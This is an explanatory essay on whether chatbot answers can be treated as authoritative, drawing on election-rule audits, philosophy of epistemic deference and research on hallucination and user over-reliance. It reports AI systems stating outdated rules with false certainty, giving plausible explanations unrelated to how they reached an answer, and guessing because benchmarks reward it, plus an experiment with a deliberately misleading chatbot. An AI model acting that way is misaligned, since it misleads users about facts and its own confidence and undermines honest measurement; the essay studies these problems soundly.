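# Whether AI outputs can be treated as authoritative sources, and what outside testing contributes

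## What it means to treat an AI output as authoritative

An authoritative source is one whose statements a reader may rely on without checking each one. Most people treat dictionaries, land registries and family doctors this way, at least on their own subjects. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many of the questions that people used to take to such sources. About half of US adults use chatbots, and 60 percent say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to survey figures in States United's *AI and Elections*, a 2026 study by a US nonprofit. Whether people may rely on these answers without checking them depends on how the systems work and on the evidence of their reliability.

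### Three ways of using an answer

An Arizona voter who votes by mail might ask a chatbot how long she has to fix the problem if officials decide that the signature on her ballot doesn't match the one on file. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, put this question to six leading models (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The right answer for the 2026 elections is five calendar days after Election Day. Five of the six models at least once gave five business days, which was the rule for elections with a federal office on the ballot until a temporary law replaced it. In November 2026 the real deadline fell on Sunday the 8th, while the old rule would have put it on Tuesday the 10th.

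The harm from the mistake depends on how the voter uses the answer. She may use it as a pointer. She learns that a deadline exists and that officials call the process "curing" a ballot, then looks it up on her county's website, and the wrong number does no harm. She may weigh it as evidence alongside what else she knows. The harm then depends on how good her other evidence is, and a memory of how things worked in 2022 would support the same wrong answer. Or she may accept the answer just because the chatbot gave it, show up on Monday, and lose her vote.

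Treating an AI system as authoritative means accepting an answer because the system gave it. This isn't foolish in itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Either way, the person needs some idea of how reliable the source is, because even someone who treats the answer as one reason among others has to decide how much weight to give it.

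### What entitles a source to be taken at its word

Arizona's election officials have a strong claim to being authoritative. The office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. States United argues that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for what it publishes about a voter's own jurisdiction. State websites vary in quality, and the officials' claim rests more on their office's role than on a perfect record.

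Most sources have no such position, and a layperson has to judge them from outside. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track record. He thought track record might be the best of them. He argued that a layperson can check an expert's track record without becoming an expert, because a question that once required expertise can become easier with time. In 2000 it took an astronomer to say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell.

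Agreement is evidence to the extent that people reached their opinions independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Similarly, a voter who asked five chatbots about her signature and got the answer "five business days" from each might feel quite sure, but de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the answers have a common cause, which is that current information is hard to find online.

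Authority also depends heavily on institutions. Marchal and colleagues note that peer review, professional incentives that reward truthfulness, and penalties for dishonesty all support the credibility of human experts. Newspapers print corrections, and registries amend their entries. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation has very few of these safeguards. No colleague reviews it before the voter reads it, and nobody sends her a correction if it is wrong. The company behind the chatbot has a reputation to lose, but that is much weaker than being accountable for getting one deadline in one state wrong.

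*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds three requirements to reliability. A system should tell users when its reliability is limited, and it should give them a practical way to inspect and contest the basis of an answer. It should also resist epistemic injustice, which means systematically downgrading or excluding some people's credibility, concepts, language or experience. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer only partly meets the second requirement, because Marchal and colleagues warn that current models can generate a plausible explanation for an answer they reached some other way.

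### How a model produces an answer

Developers first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The parameters come to hold a lot of factual information, but not as a list in which anyone could look up a particular fact. Developers then train the model further to make its answers more useful, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

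When a model receives a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The answer is the text this loop has added when it stops. Many recent models generate long reasoning before the visible answer, which can catch mistakes, but the same loop produces that reasoning. Because of the randomness, a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

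Without web search, the model has only its parameters and the words of the question. If most of the training text on this subject gave the old Arizona rule, the model will assign a high probability to "five business days" and produce a definite sentence containing it.

With web search, the model first generates a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software places text from those pages in the model's input. Then the loop runs as before. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps a good deal. De la Fuente and colleagues rated as complete only a third of the answers that cited nothing, and the model had probably not searched for those answers.

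An AI that searches the web can also repeat other people's errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a larger test, in which The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across every US county. The guides frequently contained wrong information, and often the chatbot had cited a website that was itself wrong and seemed to be partly AI-generated. A model can also misstate a page that is accurate.

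### Why a false answer can read like a true one

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The Arizona deadline counts as one, even though the rule was once real. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, in the same grammar and tone, so the wording does little to help a reader tell them apart.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model that guesses instead of admitting ignorance to a student in a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than declining to answer, however small *p* is. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points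 for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it has better than a 75 percent chance of being right.

Training on human preferences may make hallucination worse. Raters' approval is an imperfect measure of truth, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work suggesting that models trained to win approval may drift toward answers that merely sound plausible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. But voters use only a tiny fraction of those inputs, and the proof doesn't establish how often models err on that fraction.

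More encouragingly, research cited in the same paper found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. They therefore often have a basis for an honest "I'm not sure". Hallucinations have also become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

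The remaining errors are hard to spot partly because listeners learn to look for hesitation, which people usually show when they only half-remember something like a deadline. Goldman already thought that quickness and polish were poor signs of expertise in humans, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Chatbots answer quickly and fluently on nearly every subject. Shao suggests that this fluent, authoritative tone invites trust, but adds that researchers still need to test how persuasive hallucinations are. The models in the election study had this tone, frequently giving definite answers to questions whose true answer was "it depends", which de la Fuente and colleagues call "false certainty".

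### Why narrow systems are easier to validate

Some AI systems are diagnostic classifiers rather than chatbots. They take one kind of input, say a chest X-ray, and return one of a few labels, such as "signs of cancer" or "no signs". Lange (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some of these systems read medical images faster than doctors, and in some cases more accurately.

Validating a classifier that reads medical scans is laborious but conceptually simple. The testers gather scans from patients whose true condition later became clear, run the classifier on them, and count the healthy patients it flagged and the sick ones it missed. If it misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, a clinic can expect about one error in twenty on similar scans from similar patients. That estimate may not hold for other scans or patients, and Lange says users should withhold or revisit their deference when a question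 falls outside a system's "validated domain."

A chatbot's domain is anything that anyone can type, and small changes in the question can change the answer. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail explained it, though it would have been useful there too. A tester who asked only the direct question would have greatly overrated the models.

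### Kinds of test, and who runs them

Researchers use several terms with overlapping meanings for tests of AI systems. The first three below are methods, and the last two describe when testing happens.

| Term | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually to compare systems |
| Audit | Collects a system's outputs in realistic use and checks them against a separate standard, such as official rules; a bias audit checks whether the system treats groups or viewpoints differently without good reason |
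| Red-teaming | Searches deliberately for inputs or situations that make the system fail |
| Pre-deployment test | Uses any of these methods before the system reaches its users |
| Monitoring | Keeps testing after release, and collects reports of failures |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study is an audit. The researchers consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask, then used official sources to write a full, correct answer to each ordinary question before grading anything. They put 15 ordinary questions and 5 leading ones for each of ten states to six models in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. A language model made a first pass over the answers to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts then coded each one as complete, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. The leading questions, many of which assume election fraud, partly resemble red-teaming,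 though a red team would keep rewording its questions until a model failed.

AI products need monitoring because they change without notice. Around February 2, 2026, when States United was halfway through collecting answers, Google's AI summaries on election questions began turning into bare lists of links. Before the change, 55.6 percent of the summaries mentioned the state's official election site, but none of the link lists did.

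Developers test their own models, with the deepest access and a lot of expertise. They also invite or contract outsiders to do so. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) gives the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's red-teaming network as examples. Independent testers work without an invitation, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did. "External testing" means testing by anyone outside the company, invited or not.

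Longpre regards the three groups as complementary. His case for independent testers starts with scale, because about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and no company's test team speaks all those languages or includes every kind of doctor and lawyer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that outsiders can respond quickly to a new problem, and argues that policy debates focus too much on pre-release tests by developers and their contractors.

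Independence also affects whether a result should be believed. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The companies may have picked better drugs to study. Still, a reader who knows only that a developer tested its own model and got favorable results has some reason to wait for an independent test.

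This testing bears on authority because users have little else to go on when judging a new model. Testing is the main substitute for a degree or license, which the model lacks, and for long experience with it, since the company has often replaced the model by the time users have built that up. A tester with an answer key doesn't have to wait for an event, like Goldman's eclipse, to check a model's answers, and can compile a track record in a few weeks for users who could never do it themselves. Marchal and colleagues would go further, toward something like a professional exam. They want the field to agree on thresholds of competence in each subject that AI systems must meet before widespread release, with experts supervising the tests.

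A record like this covers the questions, places and versions that the testers chose. In early 2026, States United found no verifiable factual error in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google to common voter questions, mostly about three states. A few months later, de la Fuente and colleagues tested a different set of models on ten states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed. They coded 12 percent of the English answers to ordinary questions as outdated or inaccurate. Both results can be right, but the situation of the Arizona voter with a disputed signature is closer to the conditions of the later study.

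## Arguments for and against deferring to AI systems

Suppose outside testers found that a chatbot answered questions about election rules more accurately than most voters could. Voters would seem to have a good reason to trust its answers over their own. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should defer to doctors and lawyers for the same reason, and some have recently extended the argument to AI. They disagree about whether a machine can have the kind of authority a doctor has, and about what people should do with their own reasons once they have heard an authority's verdict.

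### Authority without beliefs

An epistemic authority is a person or system that is much better placed than you to find the truth in some domain and can help you do so. Lange borrows a definition of this kind from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Under this definition, authority depends on who is relying on it, so a second-year law student may be an authority on tenancy law for her grandfather but not for her professor.

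On the traditional view, a chatbot can't be an epistemic authority for anyone, because authorities must know or understand their subject, knowledge requires belief, and language models have no beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, summarizes the philosopher Rico Hauswald's 2025 response to this argument. Hauswald pointed out that people depend on language models in much the same way that novices depend on human authorities. Someone who accepts this resemblance can refuse to call the models authorities, credit them with beliefs, or, as Hauswald does, change the definition of authority. On his account, a user defers to a model by taking its output as a sign that something is true and believing it on that basis. This is appropriate if the output is reliably connected to the truth.

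Lange reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Some AI systems already outperform human experts at particular tasks, and the gap between such a system and its user resembles the gap between a specialist and a layperson. He finds the claim that these systems serve as authorities plausible enough to count against any theory that requires authorities to have beliefs.

Others draw the opposite conclusion. *Experts or Authorities?*, a 2024 journal article, denies that high predictive accuracy can give an AI system genuine expertise. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) observe that people who rely on clocks and calculators trust the design and their own experience of the device, usually without treating it as an authority.

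A voter does not need to resolve much of this dispute. A reliable system's answers are evidence whether or not it counts as an "authority", and she still has to decide how much weight to give them. Bell (2026) similarly objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald's approach of redefining the terms does little to settle when people should rely on AI. Bell prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the comparison fails.

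The factual premise that the system is better than its user matters more. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had surpassed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim.

### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* shaped much of this debate, holds that an authority's verdict should preempt, or replace, a person's own reasons. Suppose a patient thinks her rash is an allergy because she ate strawberries yesterday, and her doctor says it is an infection. According to the preemption thesis, she should believe it is an infection because the doctor does, without weighing the strawberries against the diagnosis.

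There is a good argument for deferring completely to an expert, which philosophers call the track-record argument. Lange traces it to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If a doctor is right more often than her patient, the patient will be right most often by always adopting the doctor's view. Whenever the patient gives her own judgment enough weight to reach a different conclusion, she is on average replacing a better answer with a worse one.

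Lange thinks the argument is especially appealing for AI. A narrow system doesn't get tired, gives more reproducible results than a person, and has no career to protect. The last point is less reassuring for chatbots, since companies with commercial interests build them and train them partly to win users' approval.

The main alternative is the total evidence view. Its defenders agree that an authority's verdict is strong evidence, often much stronger than anything the layperson has, but they think she should combine it with her other reasons instead of discarding them.

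### What a second opinion adds

A small calculation helps show what each side gets right. Suppose an AI answers 95 percent of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and the user answers 80 percent correctly. Assume their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the user gets wrong than on the others.

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 |
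| AI wrong | 40 | 10 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so the AI and the user agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 770 questions, and the AI is right on 760 of those, or about 98.7 percent. They disagree on 230 questions, and the AI is right on 190 of those, or about 82.6 percent.

The preemptionist's advice is excellent if the user only has to pick an answer. Even when they disagree, the AI is more likely than she is to be right, so she should follow it every time, which would get her 950 questions right. If she instead sided with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she would get only 875 right.

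But her own opinion contains information. A user who ignored it would be 95 percent confident in every answer, which is too low when she and the AI agree and much too high when they don't. The difference matters whenever she can check an answer. If she looks up the 230 disputed questions in a source that is always right, she will find 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes by checking less than a quarter of its answers, even though she is four times as likely as the AI to be wrong.

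She can use the same numbers to decide when to overrule the AI. The odds that its verdict is right are 19 to 1 (95 to 5), and the odds for her ordinary opinion are 4 to 1 (80 to 20). When they disagree, the odds in favor of the AI's answer are 19 divided by 4, or 4.75 to 1. She should go with her own answer only if her evidence on that particular question is better than 19 to 1. A current official web page may well be that strong, but a vague memory is much weaker.

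All this depends heavily on the user and the AI making mistakes independently. Suppose the user is wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, perhaps because both learned from the same outdated web pages. They then agree on 850 questions, and the AI is right on 800 of them, or about 94 percent. Agreement no longer adds confidence, and checking the disagreements finds no AI mistakes. The voter who remembers Arizona's old deadline from 2022 is in this position.

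An AI's average accuracy can also mislead a user. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time overall might be right only 60 percent of the time on rules that changed last year. If the user is still right 80 percent of the time on those questions, and errors are independent, the AI will be right in only about 27 percent of their disagreements, so she should trust her own answer. To know this, she needs the AI's accuracy on that kind of question, not just its overall score.

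### When to withhold deference

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks three familiar objections to it get worse when the authority is a machine.

One objection to preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons, is that she sometimes knows a relevant fact the expert never considered. Preemption would have her ignore it. With a human doctor, she may at least suspect that he hasn't thought of it. Lange worries that an AI system's opacity and general success will lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.

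Another objection is that preemption makes it harder for users to find out that their trust in an AI system is misplaced. Members of a closed community with a bad leader can sometimes notice that he contradicts himself or breaks the standards of his own field. An AI system may give its users fewer such clues, and it may also influence what else they read.

The remaining objection is that people stop understanding why they believe things. Lange gives the example of a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI diagnosis, without knowing which features of the case the system weighed most heavily. If the system is wrong, she has no way to notice. Human experts' reasoning can be opaque too, but a colleague can usually reconstruct roughly how they were thinking.

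Lange therefore proposes a rule of default deference. A user should defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question falls outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

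Outside testing can show which questions a system handles well and which errors recur. A user can't learn either from a single conversation. Finding out what a system handles well requires asking it many questions whose answers are already known, and an audit can reveal recurring errors. The audit by de la Fuente and colleagues gives voters in states with new rules a reason not to defer to AI systems.

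Testing also helps with the third condition, since a user needs some measure of reliability to know whether a rival source is comparable. The fourth condition depends on what information the user has herself. For example, if the county has sent her a letter with a date on it, no test of the chatbot could have included that letter.

Lange presents this as a version of the total evidence view, but in practice it is fairly close to preemption with exceptions, because the user defers whenever none of the four conditions holds. The user's own ordinary disagreement is not one of them, though in the example above the AI was about 13 times as likely to be wrong when she disagreed as when she agreed. For high-stakes decisions, it would make sense to add a fifth condition that a user who knows the subject fairly well and had reached a different answer on her own should check before acting.

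This works only as long as people keep their skills. Lange hopes that his rule will prevent "expertise atrophy", because users have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites some evidence that such atrophy already happens. In research on doctors who use AI during endoscopy, repeated deference to the system eroded their ability to make diagnoses without it. If the accuracy of the user in the example fell from 80 percent to 50 percent, her second opinion would be worthless, because the AI would be right 95 percent of the time whether or not she agreed with it.

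Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet his standard for authority. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

### Whether readers can judge a chatbot as they judge other sources

Readers can use several methods to decide whether to believe a claim on an unfamiliar website. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five of them and argues that none of them works for chatbot output.

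Readers can judge a source by whether it is an established authority and by its style. Magnus thinks a chatbot isn't the sort of thing that could be an authority, for reasons covered in the next argument. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the language and the knowledge together. A language model can produce the style without the knowledge, so its style isn't a useful clue.

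Checking a claim's plausibility works better, but only for rejecting answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. This is clearly wrong, since Popper and Lewis do not appear in the thesis's name. A plausible answer is harder to use because a chatbot may present guesses and facts in the same way, whereas a person will usually indicate when she is guessing.

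Perhaps the most natural way to test a source is to ask about something one already knows, but a chatbot can pass this test and still fail on a closely related question. A reader may trust a source that does well on the part of a subject she knows, since it would be quite a coincidence if its knowledge ran out exactly where hers did. Yet ChatGPT gave Magnus a pretty good explanation of inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then a terrible one of a closely related thesis. The earlier discussion made things worse, since ChatGPT answered that it had no information when asked about the thesis in a fresh conversation.

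Finally, a reader can compare sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and he wonders why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well needs the chatbot.

He doesn't think a general accuracy score would help much either, since models keep changing and accuracy varies with the topic and the wording.

The best reply is that a reader can use all five methods alone in a few minutes, and she can use others too. Magnus grants that his survey isn't decisive and that there may be other methods. Published outside tests are one. A tester can ask hundreds of questions on one topic, in many wordings, and repeat the test when the model changes. A voter needs to know how often her chatbot has recently been right about voting rules in states like hers, and she can do without a single figure for "how reliable chatbots are", which these tests won't produce.

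Such a result would satisfy Magnus's closing principle, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people shouldn't trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain why. His examples also come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Chatbots that search the web now often link to their sources, and a reader who opens the link can judge the page by the old methods, though she is then using the chatbot only to find the page.

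### Whether indifference to truth matters

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. Magnus argues that a chatbot can produce only bullshit, because it has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to the things they talk about. On this view, an instruction to answer truthfully is just more text for the chatbot to process. Mizrahi concludes that if language models are bullshit machines, they don't deserve the respect that people owe to an epistemic authority.

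A librarian who cares about getting things right will notice when a question is unusual and go and check. This makes her reliable on questions that nobody has tested her on. If a source has no such concern for the truth, its good record on familiar questions is weaker evidence that it will be right about unusual ones.

In the title of a reply to Mizrahi in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". People reasonably believe a thermometer even though it doesn't care about the temperature. Magnus says that he believes an online store's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no concern for truth either. In the philosophy talk *Output first*, Wyatt proposes that critics judge language models by the quality of their output and drop Frankfurt's definition of bullshit for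 this purpose.

Some evidence also suggests that predicting text can lead a model to represent more than text. Magnus discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He responds that this model saw only Othello moves, while a chatbot's training data mixes records of games with discussion of games and other text, such as Shakespeare.

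The thermometer comparison works, but somebody has to establish by testing that a chatbot's answers are reliable. People know why mercury rises, and the store's page draws on a stock database, but nobody can point to a comparably simple link between a chatbot's answer and an election deadline. The test results apply best to questions like the ones in the test.

Landes (2025) offers a more modest defense in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, arguing that people can learn from bullshit when they can check it themselves. This is true and useful, but it doesn't justify relying on an AI without checking.

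### Whether someone has to answer for the answer

Mizrahi also argues that language models can't take responsibility for what they produce. Similarly, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that people can hold a person to account for a false assertion, but not a machine. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

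Accountability does not seem necessary for an answer to be good evidence. If good tests showed that a chatbot was right about ballot deadlines 99 times out of 100, a voter would have an excellent reason to believe its answer, whether or not anybody at the company stood behind it. But accountability still matters to her. People who face consequences for mistakes have a reason to prevent them, which helps keep a source reliable after the test is over. Accountability also determines who bears the consequences when the source is wrong. If a county official gives her the wrong date, for example, she has someone to complain to.

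People and institutions can also accept responsibility for an AI system's outputs. A hospital can do this when it adopts a diagnostic system, as can a newspaper when it publishes a machine-written summary. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, suggest that companies publicly log significant model updates and retract demonstrably false outputs. They also suggest that the public help decide how much factual error is too much for a system that works autonomously in medicine or law. None of this makes the model itself accountable, but it would give users much of what they want from accountability.

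### Whether a reliable answer is enough

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes beliefs justified by the reliability of their source from beliefs justified by the believer's understanding of the reasons for them. Hila calls the second kind of justification reflective, and argues that language models can at best offer reliability. A student who copies a correct proof from a chatbot has a reliable answer but may not know why the theorem is true.

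One such student does little harm, but Hila worries about whole professions doing the same. Reliable answers make understanding seem less worth the effort, so fewer people acquire it, and those without it become worse at their jobs and at being citizens.

The obvious reply is that people have always relied on things they don't understand. Lack and colleagues cite the bioethicist Alex London's point that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Good clinical trials justify the prescription, and well-designed studies could justify the use of an AI system in the same way. Hila's own account allows for this, since a person who can't assess a claim directly can instead assess the reliability of its source, and outside tests can help her do that.

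The reply is convincing for laypeople but less so for experts. Hila thinks people have a duty to understand the reasons within their own area of competence. The voter doesn't need to know why Arizona chose five days, but somebody in the state's election office does. Outside testing also depends on such people, because someone who understands the rules has to write the answer key.

### What a trustworthy system would have to do

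Marchal and colleagues think an AI system would need competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemically virtuous behavior to deserve trust despite these objections.

A competent AI system should answer factual questions well and distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also keep up with change, for example by updating its answers about the Church's views on related issues when it receives news of a new pope.

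Falsifiability here means that users should be able to find out if an answer is wrong. The system should set out its evidence, explain how it chose its sources, and state what would make its conclusion no longer hold. For example, an answer about a deadline in Arizona could add that the deadline depends on a temporary law.

The virtues include truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a willingness to revise. Marchal and colleagues treat these as patterns of behavior, so a system can have them whatever its internal states are. They also use this point to answer the bullshit argument, since reliably avoiding false statements and admitting what it doesn't know would serve the same function in a system as a concern for truth does in a person.

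*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* adds that a system must stay honest about its limits throughout a conversation. A system that flags its uncertainty but drops the warning when the user asks "are you sure?" doesn't meet this standard. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this humility, since a system can be right and still overstate its certainty.

Testers can measure most of these properties. Falsifiability may be the hardest to secure because it depends on explanations, which can make people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Lack and colleagues think it is serious enough that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

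### Whether people notice wrong answers

Deferring to an AI system by default requires users to notice when something is wrong. Lack and colleagues review several relevant experiments, though they didn't run one themselves. Many chatbots now display a version of their reasoning, often in the first person, as if the user were watching someone think. This displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

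In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, lay participants and primary care doctors made diagnoses using AI explanations, some of them written by language models. The laypeople became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice. Another study gave participants AI outputs with several kinds of explanation, and many failed to notice when two explanations stressed opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't." That conclusion is close to preemption in practice, and it illustrates the assumption Lange worries about.

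Experiments have found that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. Citations are better in principle, because readers can follow them. But Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against a source.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested deference more directly in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give correct answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others.

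In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was accurate, and 15 points worse when it was faulty. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* puts acceptance at 80 percent, possibly because that figure covers only part of the data.

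In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the share of faulty advice participants rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent, which means they still failed to reject most of it. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to mislead, as were those who scored lower on fluid intelligence.

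The participants' decision to defer may have been reasonable. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave as saying that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because a system with a better record than the user could plausibly improve the user's results. Their figures support this. If having the chatbot always raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, it would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Even a chatbot that was wrong on half the puzzles would help by 5 points on average. The participants may also have known from experience that chatbots usually solve such puzzles, and nobody had warned them that this one was sabotaged.

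It is more worrying that the participants so rarely caught the errors, since they could have checked the puzzle answers with a little arithmetic. A person who takes the chatbot's answer without forming her own also has no second opinion whose disagreement could alert her to a mistake. The voter is worse off than the participants in one respect, because she can't work out a filing deadline by thinking harder and will catch the mistake only if she looks at another source.

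## Measuring whether answers are correct and supported by their sources

A voter who can't work out a deadline herself needs someone else to measure how often chatbots get deadlines wrong. But from one run of one test, a tester can truthfully report that a leading model errs 12, 13 or 57 percent of the time, depending on the denominator.

### What testers count

Suppose two systems are given the same 100 questions. System A gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. System B answers all 100, getting 76 right and 24 wrong.

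| Measure | How to compute it | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 70% | 76% |
| Abstention rate | Questions declined ÷ all questions | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | Wrong answers ÷ (right + wrong answers) | 12.5% | 24% |

System B is more accurate in the usual sense, but a person who believed every answer would get 24 false beliefs from B and only 10 from A. When A declined to answer, she would at least have reason to look elsewhere. For someone deciding whether to trust a system's answers without checking them, the error rate among attempted answers is the most useful of these figures. It should be reported with the abstention rate, because a system could cut its errors to almost nothing by declining almost every question.

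To measure calibration, testers collect a confidence level with each answer, group the answers by level, and count how many in each group are right. If only 70 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are right, a user who relies on the stated confidence will check the answers too little.

An answer is grounded if the sources it cites fully support it. Grounding is separate from correctness. A chatbot can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong, as The Washington Post found with its voter guides, or give the right date with a link to a page that never mentions it. Grounding matters even when the answer is right, because the user doesn't know that it is right and the link is usually her quickest way to check.

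### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

System B could be System A with guesses in place of its 20 refusals, if 6 of those guesses happened to be right. The change would add 6 correct answers and 14 false ones without any gain in knowledge, yet any leaderboard that sorts by accuracy would rank B higher.

Kalai and colleagues use a similar pair of models to explain why hallucination persists, comparing models to students guessing in an exam. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

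This is why they doubt that more hallucination tests will help much. A model trained to answer "I don't know" would score higher on the new test but lower on the nine widely followed ones. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

A model will have many occasions to guess, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should make up at least a fifth of them. State election deadlines are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays, though most appear in print more than once.

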